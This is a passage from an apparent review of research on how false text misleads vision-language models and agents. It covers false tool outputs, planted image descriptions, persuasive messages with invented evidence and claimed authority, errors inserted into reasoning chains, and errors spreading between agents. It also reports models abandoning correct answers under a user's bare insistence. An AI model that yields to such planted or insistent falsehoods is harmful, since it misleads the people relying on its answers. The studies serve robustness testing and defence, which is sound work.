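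The classifier's text input contains the question and its answer options, shortened versions of the earlier reasoning and tool outputs, and the name and arguments of the proposed call. A small language model converts this text into 384 numbers. Nine more numbers encode how far the run has progressed, whether this is the first call, whether the agent has already used the same tool, and which of the six tools it proposes to call. Logistic regression combines all these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the call runs if the score is at least 0.5. The decision takes less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core.

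Ideally, each training example would show how a run ended both with and without the call. A recorded run shows only one of these outcomes, so Liu and colleagues used the probe as a substitute. They labelled a call as worth running only if it flipped the answer from wrong to right and the run ended with the right answer. In the pool from the five benchmarks, 5.5% of calls met this condition, less than half the 11.8% that were helpful by the probe alone. The two sets of calls overlap only in part, but the gap suggests that many of the helpful flips did not lead to a right final answer.

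The classifier predicts this label only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.66. AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen worthwhile call above a randomly chosen other call, so guessing would give 0.50. The table shows the results of using the classifier to control the agent, along with simpler versions and two attempts to get the same effect through instructions. Accuracy is averaged over the five benchmarks, and token counts (tokens are the units of text a model processes) are relative to the agent without controls.

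| Control on Qwen3-VL-30B | Accuracy | Tokens | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Classifier trained on a different dataset | 71.2% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Classifier trained on the five benchmarks | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Same, using only the type of tool | 72.1% | 75% | 1.34 |
| Same, using only the nine simple features | 71.8% | 69% | 0.97 |
| Same, using only the text | 70.7% | 75% | 0.98 |
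| Instruction to use tools sparingly | 69.8% | 99% | 2.40 |
| Agent judges whether each call is worthwhile | 60.0% | 126% | 5.88 |

The saving is large with both training sets. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The classifier trained on the five benchmarks added 1.7 points, but it had apparently learned from nearly all the test questions in four of them. Its training pool contains 191 runs from V\* Bench, which has 191 questions, and the counts for three other benchmarks also match their full size or fall short by only three. The version trained on a different dataset is a fairer test, and it added only 0.3 points.

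On the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, a classifier trained on other datasets cut tool calls from 1.34 to 0.20 per question, and accuracy stayed at about 75%. Training the classifier on the five benchmarks instead lowered the model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

The type of tool alone is enough to get most of the improvement. A version of the classifier whose only input is whether the agent has proposed OCR, detection, cropping or another tool comes within 0.4 points of the full classifier, although it saves fewer tokens. Much of the waste therefore comes from particular tools that this agent calls too often. A developer could find these tools by running the probe on a sample of questions, then restrict them with a fixed rule.

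Few of the tool calls seem to have been necessary. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the agent made 0.31 calls per question and still scored 71.5%, slightly more than with unrestricted tools. This doesn't hold for every model or toolset, since GPT-4o gained 14 points on V\* Bench when Hu and colleagues gave it their tools.

When the agent had to make the same decision itself, judging whether each call was worthwhile, it made more than twice as many calls and its accuracy fell by almost 11 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly had little effect on resource use. It raised accuracy by between 2 and 3 points on two sets of high-resolution images but lowered it by almost 6 on V\* Bench, where the targets are small. These results come from two prompts on one model, so they provide little evidence about models trained to check themselves.

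### What the classifier cannot catch

The classifier never receives the image or the output of the call it is judging. In one example, the agent has to count the stones in a picture and proposes running the detector. Without the classifier, the detector marks three stones and the agent answers three. With the classifier, the call gets a score of 0.31, the detector does not run, and the agent answers four. The score reflects only the wording of the question and the choice of tool, so it can't reflect whether the stones are easy to see or whether the detector would have counted them correctly.

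The classifier is also not trained to recognise misleading outputs, because calls that make a right answer wrong get the same "not worth running" label as calls that change nothing. Most of the calls it removed would have left the answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues cite the collapse on Visual Genome as a reason to intervene before the tool is called, but they did not test the classifier on those false reports.

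Blocking calls reduces the number of outputs that could be wrong. If errors were spread evenly over all calls, cutting calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 would remove about 63% of the errors, but also about 63% of the correct outputs. Losing correct outputs can lower accuracy on questions that depend on small print or tiny objects, where the tool may supply the only usable evidence. If the classifier allows a call and the detector wrongly returns "not found", that report still enters the context, and nothing in this design compares it with the image.

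## A false image description placed before the question

Unlike a detector report, which usually makes one claim, a caption makes many, and one false statement can sit among ten true ones. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure systematically how such a statement affects a later answer when the model can still see the image. They began with a small trial in which GPT-4V and two open models described pictures. When a description contained a mistake, the researchers asked the model about the mistaken detail. On questions that the model could answer correctly without the description, more than 59% of the answers repeated the mistake when the description was present.

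Each model makes different mistakes, so this kind of trial is hard to scale or compare across models. The researchers therefore produced false descriptions that they could give to every model.

### Writing the false descriptions

Their test set, MMHalSnowball, contains 4,973 short conversations. Each starts from a question and answer in GQA, a collection of questions about the Visual Genome photographs. ChatGPT turned the question and answer into a statement of fact, then replaced the answer with a short, incompatible one that was visually very different. It wrote a fluent description of under 100 words around the false statement, using human annotators' notes about regions of the image. It then checked whether the description contradicted the right answer and supported the false one, and the researchers discarded the descriptions that failed. Three people reviewed a sample of 400 and judged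 that between 95% and 99% of the descriptions, depending on the reviewer, supported the false answer.

One photograph shows a skateboarder in mid-air. The description mentions his grey T-shirt, dark blue helmet and green wristband, and twice misstates the colour of his trousers as red. The question is what colour the trousers are.

The description appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply to a request to describe the image. This setup is closer to an agent that writes its own captions than to one that receives them from a separate tool. The image stays in the context throughout. For comparison, each model also answers the question with the image but no description.

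The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = questions answered correctly alone but with the planted false answer after the description ÷ questions answered correctly alone

The weak flip rate has the same denominator but counts every answer that stops being right, whether or not it is the planted one.

### How often the answer flipped

The table gives accuracy and flip rates for four of the 16 models.

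| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy after the false description | Flip rate | Weak flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.24% | 14.96% | 78.21% | 81.29% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 72.07% | 14.74% | 78.21% | 81.45% |
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 2.63% | 93.07% | 96.79% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | 52.00% | 23.30% | 27.69% |

Every open model lost at least 31 points. Almost doubling the size of LLaVA-1.5 made no difference, and CogVLM, one of the best models when asked the questions alone, was the most easily misled. GPT-4V lost only 8.5 points, and in some replies it pointed out that the earlier description was wrong.

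That small net loss is the result of a larger loss partly offset by gains. A weak flip rate of 27.69% means that GPT-4V lost about 17 points on questions it had answered correctly without a description. To end at 52.00%, it must have gained about 8 points on questions it had not answered correctly before. Some of these gains may be unrelated to vision, because GPT-4V refused to answer around 12% of the questions when it had no description.

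Which false statements spread most depends on the model.

| Kind of false statement | Example | Flip rate, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flip rate, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | A tree behind a bird | 98.79% | 10.01% |
| Wrong object | A cat beside a man | 79.30% | 21.83% |
| Wrong attribute | Red trousers | 78.85% | 21.87% |
| Wrong relation | A watermelon on the right | 57.07% | 45.78% |

LLaVA-1.5 did worst on invented objects, accepting almost all of them, and best on false relations. Most of the other open models also did worst on invented objects. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models tend to answer yes, which is always wrong for invented objects because the question asks whether the object is in the image. GPT-4V did best on invented objects, rejecting most of them, and worst on false relations, accepting nearly half.

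### The same description with the fact corrected

A longer context could have lowered accuracy by itself, so the researchers ran two controls on the open models. In one, they replaced the false description with an exchange unrelated to the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B then scored 65.35%, about 6 points less than with the question alone. In the other, they used a description that included the true fact, and accuracy rose to 89.28%.

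The first control also provides a baseline, which the study of harmful detector outputs lacked. After irrelevant text, LLaVA-1.5 lost 21.06% of the answers it had got right, compared with 81.29% after the false description. About a fifth of its right answers were therefore unstable under any added text, partly because the researchers sampled the replies at random. CogVLM lost only 4.17% after irrelevant text. The controls did not include GPT-4V, so some of its 27.69% loss may be ordinary variation.

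The second control shows that relying on text helps when the text is right. As a rough estimate, if a share *p* of descriptions are right about the detail in question and the rest are wrong, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy is 89.28*p* + 14.96(1 − *p*). This exceeds its score without a description, 71.24, once *p* is above about 76%. A captioner that gets the relevant detail right nine times out of ten would therefore raise the average score, even though the model would almost always adopt the captioner's errors. The calculation assumes that every description mentions the relevant detail and that captioner errors do not cluster on images the model also finds hard.

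### Residual visual decoding

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every candidate token a score. Residual visual decoding computes these scores twice, once from the full conversation and once from only the image and the current question, and mixes them:

score = α × (score from image and question) + (1 − α) × (score from image, conversation and question)

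At α = 0 the model works as usual. At α = 1 it ignores the description, as if it had been asked the question alone. A fixed high α would be harmful when the answer depends on something said earlier, so the method sets α separately for each token. It makes a third prediction from the question without the image and measures how far this differs from the prediction with the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. A large difference suggests that the question is about the image. In the main experiments, α was twice this difference, capped at 1.

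The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 14.96% to 32.84% and cut its flip rate from 78.21% to 53.52%. For ShareGPT4V, another open model, accuracy rose from 15.91% to 37.50%. Asking the model to answer from the given image did not help, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.96% to 13.41%.

To test whether the models could still use the conversation, the researchers hid a random six-digit number in a true description and asked for it afterwards. LLaVA-1.5's score on this test fell only from 92.84% to 91.54%. A more aggressive version, which measured the difference differently, raised accuracy after false descriptions to 53.85% but lowered the score on the hidden number to 66.37%. The method cannot tell whether the earlier text is true, so it can only give all of that text less weight, including correct descriptions.

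The gains from residual visual decoding nearly disappeared on a harder test, *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which consists of six-turn conversations about images. In the third turn, the user asks a question that takes a false detail for granted. The fourth turn refers back to that detail as "it" or "they", and the fifth asks the model to reason from it. With residual visual decoding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 32.75% to 32.80% on the third turn, from 8.60% to 8.95% on the fourth and from 3.15% to 3.30% on the fifth. This is probably because removing the earlier conversation does not remove a falsehood contained in the question itself, and a question about "it" makes little sense without that conversation.

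Newer models vary widely on this test. On the fifth turn, Kimi K2.5 answered 65.15% correctly, GPT-5 49.35% and Qwen3-VL-32B 9.35%. On the last turn, when the user asks the model to look closely at the image again, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.35%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the visual information had remained available but that the text had suppressed it. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because the last turn asks a different question from the fifth and a request to look again hints that something was wrong.

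### Text that argues against the image

The descriptions in MMHalSnowball state a falsehood in passing. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested text that argues for a falsehood. To build their dataset, ConText-VQA, they took 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. For each question, they chose a wrong option that the models had found relatively plausible and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

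The messages use four strategies: repetition, apparent logic, claimed authority and emotional language. In one example, the highest bird in a photograph is in flight, but the messages describe it as sitting. The version using apparent logic cites the lack of motion blur. In the version that claims authority, a supposed expert reports that image analysis tools have confirmed the folded wings. In their instructions, the researchers asked for at least one piece of invented technical evidence, such as a heatmap, a segmentation label or a bounding box, so parts of the messages resemble false tool outputs.

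The table gives accuracy after one message for five of the models and the average for all 11. Without the message, every figure would be 100%.

| Model | Average | Logic | Repetition | Emotion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 79.6% | 26.4% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 42.6% | 81.8% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
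| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 10.5% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| All 11 models | 51.7% | 43.5% | 50.9% | 61.5% | 51.3% |

After one false image description, the models lost almost half of their correct answers. When the open model InternVL-3-8B changed its answer, it often did so with high confidence. Neutral text of the same length had little effect, with GPT-4o still answering 99.2% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 97.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the first exposure. When one false description preceded three rounds of neutral text, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 70.1% after the first round to 68.7% after the fourth.

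Questions that need background knowledge or reasoning were more vulnerable (78.1% average error rate) than those about visible objects (47.9%). These figures may not be exact, since the rates across all question types imply an overall error rate of about 56%, while the main results imply 48%.

It is not clear how far these results apply to captioners. The false text comes from a user who rejects the right answer, and developers train models to be responsive to users. GPT-4o abandoned the right answer far more often after bare insistence than after detailed false evidence, which looks more like deference than a mistaken reading of the image. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible. A caption comes without a user's insistence, so a model that defers to users might resist captions better. The questions were also easy for every model, and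 on harder images a model has less visual evidence to set against the text. Every answer was correct at the start, so the false text could only lower accuracy.

### False captions that raised accuracy

Some models lose little or nothing when a description is false. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a misleading description for each of 1,000 questions about everyday images, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.51% to 50.79%. Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.88% to 68.17%, although it scored only 16.17% with the false text and no image. A rise of 1.3 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, and the same model lost 7 points on mathematical problems with figures. But the result shows that a description that would mislead a model with only the text can do almost no harm when the model checks it against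 the image.

*HIVE* (2026), by He, Wang and colleagues, reports that hallucinated captions often raise accuracy. A model is simply asked to describe each image and writes several captions, so any errors arise naturally rather than being planted. Three automatic checkers then classify each caption as faithful or hallucinated by vote. For images with captions of both kinds, the researchers ask a yes-or-no question twice, once with each kind of caption beside the image.

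The table shows accuracy with a faithful caption, then with a hallucinated one.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (GQA) | 71.36 → 74.22 | 62.02 → 61.03 | 75.23 → 75.69 | 69.88 → 67.90 |
| Can a robot grasp this object? | 53.25 → 55.76 | 50.29 → 50.71 | 49.88 → 51.15 | 51.54 → 54.12 |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 63.88 → 75.64 | 54.19 → 61.02 | 67.23 → 67.90 | 58.71 → 75.62 |
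| Which blight does this tomato leaf have? | 62.73 → 77.41 | 55.28 → 72.50 | 62.71 → 70.98 | 67.84 → 77.66 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons and fell in the other two, both on GQA, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-4o gained 11.76 points on skin lesions. It also gained 4.46 and 3.18 points on parts of two general benchmarks, MMStar and MMBench. Results on five text-only tasks ranged from a loss of 13.8 points to a gain of 6.7.

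He and colleagues say the gains arise because the visual evidence is incomplete. A faithful caption describes only what is plainly visible, which may not be enough to answer the question. A speculative caption adds a hypothesis, which they call an anchor, that the model can reason towards. In their skin example, the faithful caption mentions asymmetry and irregular borders, which are standard warning signs of melanoma, and the model wrongly calls the lesion malignant. The hallucinated caption adds a vascular feature that is not faithful to the image but suggests seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the model correctly answers that the lesion is benign.

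To test whether the false details mattered, the researchers took cases that the model got right only with the hallucinated caption and masked the key false words. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 38.0% on the skin cases and to 70.0% on the tomato leaves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected the cases for their right answers, and rerunning the model without any masking would probably also have produced some wrong ones. They also did not mask an equal number of other words for comparison.

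The size of the gain also depends heavily on how the captions were generated. With GPT-4o on skin lesions, the effect was +9.26 points at a sampling temperature of 0 (temperature controls how random the wording is), −5.05 at 0.3, +11.76 at 0.6 and +3.70 at 0.9. At 0.6, changing the maximum caption length from 256 tokens to 128 or 1,024 turned the gain into a small loss. The headline results for GPT-4o use the settings that worked best on all three specialised image tasks, which makes the effect look larger than it would under settings fixed in advance. Two rewordings of the prompt still gave gains of 4.55 and 5.00 points on skin lesions, so the direction of the effect may be more reliable than its size. But in a test of three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, only the 32-billion-parameter model gained, by 9.4 points, while the 7-billion and 72-billion versions lost 6.2 and 4.9.

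### What counts as a hallucinated caption

The comparison depends on the automatic labels. The checkers were right 81.76% of the time on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA contains no images, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the checkers can compare a caption with a picture. In a more relevant test, they were right on 83.72% of 180 captions that people had labelled by hand, 20 from each of the nine tasks. Only 80 of those captions came from the image tasks, and the researchers don't give a separate figure for them.

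Random labelling mistakes would shrink the measured effect, not create it. If 18% of the captions in each group belonged in the other, the measured difference would be about 64% of the true one. Systematic mistakes are a greater concern. He and colleagues mention image input for only one of the three checkers, as an optional variant. A checker without the image can judge only whether a caption sounds plausible, and it might flag a specific but correct observation as speculation.

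The definition has the same weakness, since it treats unverifiable content as hallucination. A caption that correctly guesses a diagnosis may therefore count as hallucinated. The prompt for skin images makes such guesses likely, because it tells the model it is an expert dermatoscopist. In the researchers' tomato example, both captions mention darkened leaf edges, and it is hard to see what is false in the one labelled hallucinated. When random labels replaced the checkers' labels, the differences shrank to between 0.17 and 1.23 points. The checkers' labels therefore reflect something that affects accuracy, but it could be how specific a caption is rather than whether it is false.

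He and colleagues define a baseline condition, the image without any caption, but report results only for the two kinds of caption. GPT-4o scored 75.64% on skin lesions with a false caption and 63.88% with a faithful one, but it may have done just as well or better with the image alone. If it scored 78% with the image alone, both captions would have lowered the model's score, the faithful one more so. In their skin example, the faithful caption led the model to the wrong diagnosis, which shows how this could happen.

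### Do the two results conflict?

MMHalSnowball and HIVE both include questions from GQA, but their results differ greatly. Replacing a true description with a false one cost LLaVA-1.5 about 74 points in MMHalSnowball. In HIVE, replacing a faithful caption with a hallucinated one changed accuracy on GQA by between −2.0 and +2.9 points. HIVE's models are stronger, but the choice of false descriptions probably explains more of the difference. Every false description in MMHalSnowball supports a wrong answer to the question that follows, so a model that accepts it will answer wrongly. A naturally hallucinated caption may contain an error that is irrelevant to the question, such as the wrong hat on a passer-by when the question is about a dog. In the propagation formula, the acceptance rate could be equally high in both studies while the chance that the error decides the answer is far lower in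 HIVE.

The true captions also differ, since those in MMHalSnowball always contain the answer, while those in HIVE may be accurate but unhelpful. This makes it easier for a hallucinated caption to outperform a true one in HIVE.

The results are therefore compatible. A false caption can help when the false detail happens to point towards the right answer, a case that MMHalSnowball excludes by design. But the mechanism that He and colleagues describe can also lead to wrong answers. If the lesion were a melanoma, the same invented vascular feature would still suggest the same harmless growth.

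Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 lesions are benign and 20 are malignant. With faithful captions, the model is right about 50 of the benign lesions and 14 of the malignant ones, or 64% overall. If hallucinated captions make it more likely to answer "benign", it might be right about 66 benign lesions and 10 malignant ones. Accuracy would rise to 76%, about the same gain as GPT-4o's, but missed cancers would also rise, from 6 to 10. HIVE reports only accuracy for this task, so its figures cannot rule this out. He and colleagues do not recommend hallucination as a deliberate strategy.

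## A wrong statement carried forward through reasoning steps and between agents

In the caption experiments, the model usually answered as soon as it had read the false description. An agent often reasons through several more steps, each of which can build on the error. In an example from *HopChain* (2026), the model made the error itself while reading a diagram. It correctly inferred that the highest of three arcs stood for summer, the middle one for spring and the lowest for winter. It then misjudged which arc a label pointed to and, reasoning soundly from that mistake, answered "spring" instead of "summer".

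### One false element in a reasoning chain

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted similar errors in reasoning about short videos. They found that once a false statement is in the reasoning, models tend to stick to the text and neglect frames that contradict it, a tendency they call textual inertia.

The videos come from STAR, a collection of real-world clips with questions about what a person could do or will probably do next. The clips average about eight seconds. The researchers kept 100 of an initial 590 questions for which the reasoning was consistent with the right answer. They removed the answer options so that models could not answer by elimination.

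GPT-4o cut repetition from each reasoning chain, divided the rest into steps, and listed the entities, attributes and relations in each step. For "the man puts a blue towel on the chair", it would list the man, the towel and the chair as entities, the towel's colour as an attribute, and "on" as a relation.

The researchers then changed one element. For an entity, GPT-4o proposed five replacements that were plausible in context but false, each meant to lead to a different wrong conclusion. The researchers used the replacement that the tested model itself found most probable:

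score = ½ × (average log-probability of the replacement's tokens + average log-probability of the whole sentence's tokens)

Log-probabilities are negative, and more likely text scores closer to zero. If "blanket" scored −1.0 as a word and −2.0 in its sentence, its combined score would be −1.5, and it would be chosen over "laptop", whose scores of −3.0 and −2.4 combine to −2.7. The planted error is therefore the candidate that the scoring model rates most likely. This makes the test harder than one with random mistakes, although a model probably also rates its own hallucinations as likely.

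Zhu and colleagues inserted the false element into the first, second or third step. They gave the model the video and the chain up to the end of that step, and the model had to write the rest. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled three continuations for each question.

### Four outcomes

A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the continuations and assigned each to one of four outcomes:

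- Contamination: the false element affects the reasoning. For example, the model repeats it as fact or invents visual details to explain it.
- Silent correction: the model describes what the video shows and never mentions the false element.
- Explicit correction: the model states that the earlier text is wrong and cites the video.
- Collapse: the model repeats itself or produces incoherent text.

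The table gives averages over the five models.

| False element | Step | Right answers | Contamination | Silent correction | Explicit correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | First | 39.4% | 83.8% | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Entity | Second | 38.8% | 88.4% | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| Entity | Third | 56.4% | 84.2% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Attribute | First | 58.4% | 60.0% | 39.6% | 0.2% |
| Attribute | Second | 65.2% | 64.0% | 35.0% | 0.8% |
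| Attribute | Third | 67.2% | 64.8% | 34.2% | 0.8% |
| Relation | First | 47.8% | 78.6% | 20.8% | 0.4% |
| Relation | Second | 56.2% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Relation | Third | 71.4% | 67.0% | 30.4% | 2.6% |

Collapse did not exceed 1% for any model. Explicit correction peaked at 7%, for LongVILA-R1-7B with a false entity in the third step. Silent correction was much more common, especially for attributes, so the statement in Zhu and colleagues' abstract that models correct themselves in less than 10% of cases is true only of explicit correction.

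False entities did the most damage at every step. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models are particularly vulnerable to errors that conflict with how they represent objects. A simpler explanation is that replacing one object with another changes what a person can do with it, while the colour of a towel often doesn't affect what happens next.

A model can answer correctly even when its reasoning is marked as contaminated. With a false entity in the third step, 56.4% of answers were right, although the judge marked 84.2% of the reasoning as contaminated. The judge's instructions define contamination broadly, including cases where the model considers whether the object is the true one or the false one, and cases where it answers correctly but mentions the false object in describing the scene. Some of the reasoning marked as contaminated may therefore be the start of a correction. The two percentages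 may also be based on different ways of counting runs, because the researchers mention both a majority vote over three attempts and a pass@3 setting, which normally counts a question as solved if any of the three is right.

### Why errors at the first step do the most harm

Moving the error from the first step to the third raised average accuracy by 17 points for entities, 9 for attributes and 24 for relations. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the true statements that precede a later error. When the first step is false, the model has no correct reasoning to compare it with and must rely on the video. When the third step is false, the model can stay consistent with the two true steps before it. On this account, the gain comes from the surrounding text rather than from better use of the video.

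The contamination rates fit this account fairly well. They fell for relations, but hardly changed for entities and rose slightly for attributes. In terms of the propagation formula, the models adopted a false entity about as often at the third step as at the first, but the false entity determined the answer less often. A late error may also do less damage because the chain may already contain the observation that determines the correct answer.

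Individual results vary. The two Keye models, which specialise in video, were 3 and 4 points less accurate on attributes when the error came third than when it came first. With 100 questions, differences of that size could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also give no accuracy for unaltered chains, so their figures do not show how much the errors reduced accuracy.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that the position of a change in the reasoning matters for text-only models too. The study took correct reasoning chains from nine models and changed them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Earlier changes did more harm, and larger models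 were more robust. The effect of position therefore can't be due only to poor use of images.

But these models recovered from most errors. In most conditions they still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the reasoning more than 200% longer. Von Recum and colleagues found that short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", often preceded a recovery. In a mathematical problem, all the information is in the text, so a model can rework a step it has flagged as doubtful.

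Zhu and colleagues also tested whether repetition strengthens an error. When the false word appeared twice in the reasoning, they removed one occurrence. Contamination fell slightly for some models, but explicit correction rarely increased. Judging by the percentages, these subsets held only 11 to 27 questions, and most changes amounted to three or fewer.

### Recovering from an image or from text

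The models in Zhu and colleagues' study are small and now dated. Lyu and colleagues tested ten newer open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, by placing a false sentence at the start of each model's reasoning. Their 3,000 questions concern photographs, charts and mathematical problems shown as images. They measured recovery from the false sentence only on questions that a model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one.

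On photographs, the models recovered from 49.8% of false statements on average, ranging from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. Recovery was higher on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%), where a false number is more likely to conflict with other printed values. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family did only slightly better on photographs, with recovery at 37% for both 4 and 9 billion parameters and 50% for 35 billion.

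Lyu and colleagues tested whether the difficulty lay in the image by replacing each image with text containing the same fact. One photograph shows a tennis player in black shorts, and the false sentence describes them as blue. The replacement text mentions the black shorts alongside a racket with a blue grip and some blue netting, so the model still has to find the right detail. Average recovery on the photograph questions rose from 50% to 86% with text. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40% to 95%, but one of the ten models, Qwen3.6-35B, did slightly worse.

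More than half of the recoveries were silent, as in the video study. Models can also correct an error without using the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models that rejected false statements by using general knowledge, such as the fact that a kite usually flies high and is unlikely to be below a volleyball.

On photographs, all ten models recovered from the false statement less often when it began with "Looking at the image". Across all three kinds of question, this phrase lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate from 61.1% to 43.8%. An agent that restates a tool's caption as its own observation might similarly make an error in the caption harder to recover from, although Lyu and colleagues did not test tool outputs.

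Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%. How well a model resists errors in its own reasoning therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it resists errors from someone else.

### Looking back at the frames

A model can write that it is checking the image again without using what the image shows, so having it look again may not correct an early error. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, using 800 pairs of nearly identical images with different right answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, they swapped in the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let it continue.

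The largest model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image. After the swap it scored 34.1%. When the user asked it to check in a new message, with the same earlier reasoning in the context, it scored 85.4%. The model could therefore detect the difference, but generating its own reminder to check did not make it use the new image.

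Versions trained to reason at length did worse. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the reasoning version lost 48.3 points after the swap, while the ordinary version lost 17.9. The same can happen with a natural mistake. In an example from *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a model misread an image at the start and later generated extra visual tokens to re-examine it, but did not correct its mistake.

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, Active Visual-Context Refinement, therefore fetches frames from the video instead of relying on a written promise to look. It needs no training and works as follows:

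1. When the model is uncertain, it produces a special marker and predicts the start and end of the relevant part of the video.
2. A program extracts the frames from that interval, and the model reasons from them. If the predicted times are invalid, the model gets the whole video again.
3. After a correction or a very repetitive passage, the model writes a short summary of the facts it has established. Zhu and colleagues call this folding.
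4. An evaluator looks for signs of doubt and for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. If it finds any, the model starts again and has to consult the video.

It is unclear what happens to the false text in the third step. The researchers write in their introduction that folding physically removes it, but their description of the method has the summary added to the existing history "instead of discarding" the history. The difference matters because a false sentence that stays in the context can continue to influence what the model writes.

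They tested the method on false entities with Keye-preview-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table averages both models and the first two steps.

| Method | Right answers | Contamination | Explicit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.5% | 86.0% | 1.0% |
| Instruction to attend to visual details | 34.5% | 84.0% | 1.5% |
| Written self-check, no new frames | 35.0% | 81.3% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 42.0% | 63.0% | 26.0% |
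| Full method without looking back | 33.8% | 83.8% | 1.5% |
| Full method without the summary | 39.3% | 67.0% | 20.5% |

The full method raised accuracy by 8.5 points, mostly by looking back for new frames. Without new frames, the summary barely helped, presumably because the model had no correction to summarise. Adding the summary to a method that already looked back raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and by 0 to 4 points across the four settings. Each setting had 100 questions, so this gain could be due to chance.

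This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing false text, because leaving out the summary also leaves out a restatement of the true facts, which could help. A cleaner experiment would delete the false sentence after the model has looked back, add nothing, and compare the result with a run that keeps the sentence. Zhu and colleagues also do not test the restart in the fourth step separately.

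Even with the full method, 63% of the reasoning was contaminated. One likely reason is that the model looks back only when it is uncertain, and the researchers chose the false elements because the model found them plausible. SeeingEye has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues did not run their method on correct chains, so it is unknown how often the method would wrongly change a true statement.

### Descriptions passed from agent to agent

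When several agents work on the same question and read each other's messages, one agent's misreading can reach all the others. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in systems where every agent also sees the image.

Yu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it produces text. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the share going to the image fell from 0.165 in the first agent's turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth. The share going to the instructions, which contain the earlier agents' messages, rose. They conclude that later agents rely increasingly on text.

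Some of this decline may occur simply because attention weights always add up to one, so each additional message takes a share. Low attention to the image also does not prove that an agent will accept a false message. Lyu and colleagues found that, in most of their comparisons, models that adopted a false statement gave the image about as much attention as models that recovered.

Yu and colleagues developed ViF, which keeps visual information available by passing part of the processed image from one agent to the next along with the text. A vision-language model divides an image into many small pieces, called visual tokens, and processes them in a series of layers. The researchers looked for tokens whose attention rises to a single peak in the middle layers and then falls. These tokens were few but important. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, blanking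 out a quarter of them in the middle layers lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 52.9%, about the level of guessing. Blanking out the same share of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 78.9%.

ViF selects these tokens when an agent processes the image. A small additional network combines them with the instructions so that they reflect the question. The system then inserts them into the next agent's input, between the image and the text, so that agent receives the previous agent's words together with some of the visual evidence behind them. ViF also shifts some attention in the middle layers from instructions and little-used visual tokens to the other visual tokens.

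To measure how far errors spread, the researchers defined a snowballing score:

score = average over all agents of severity ÷ (1 + e^(D/2 − d))

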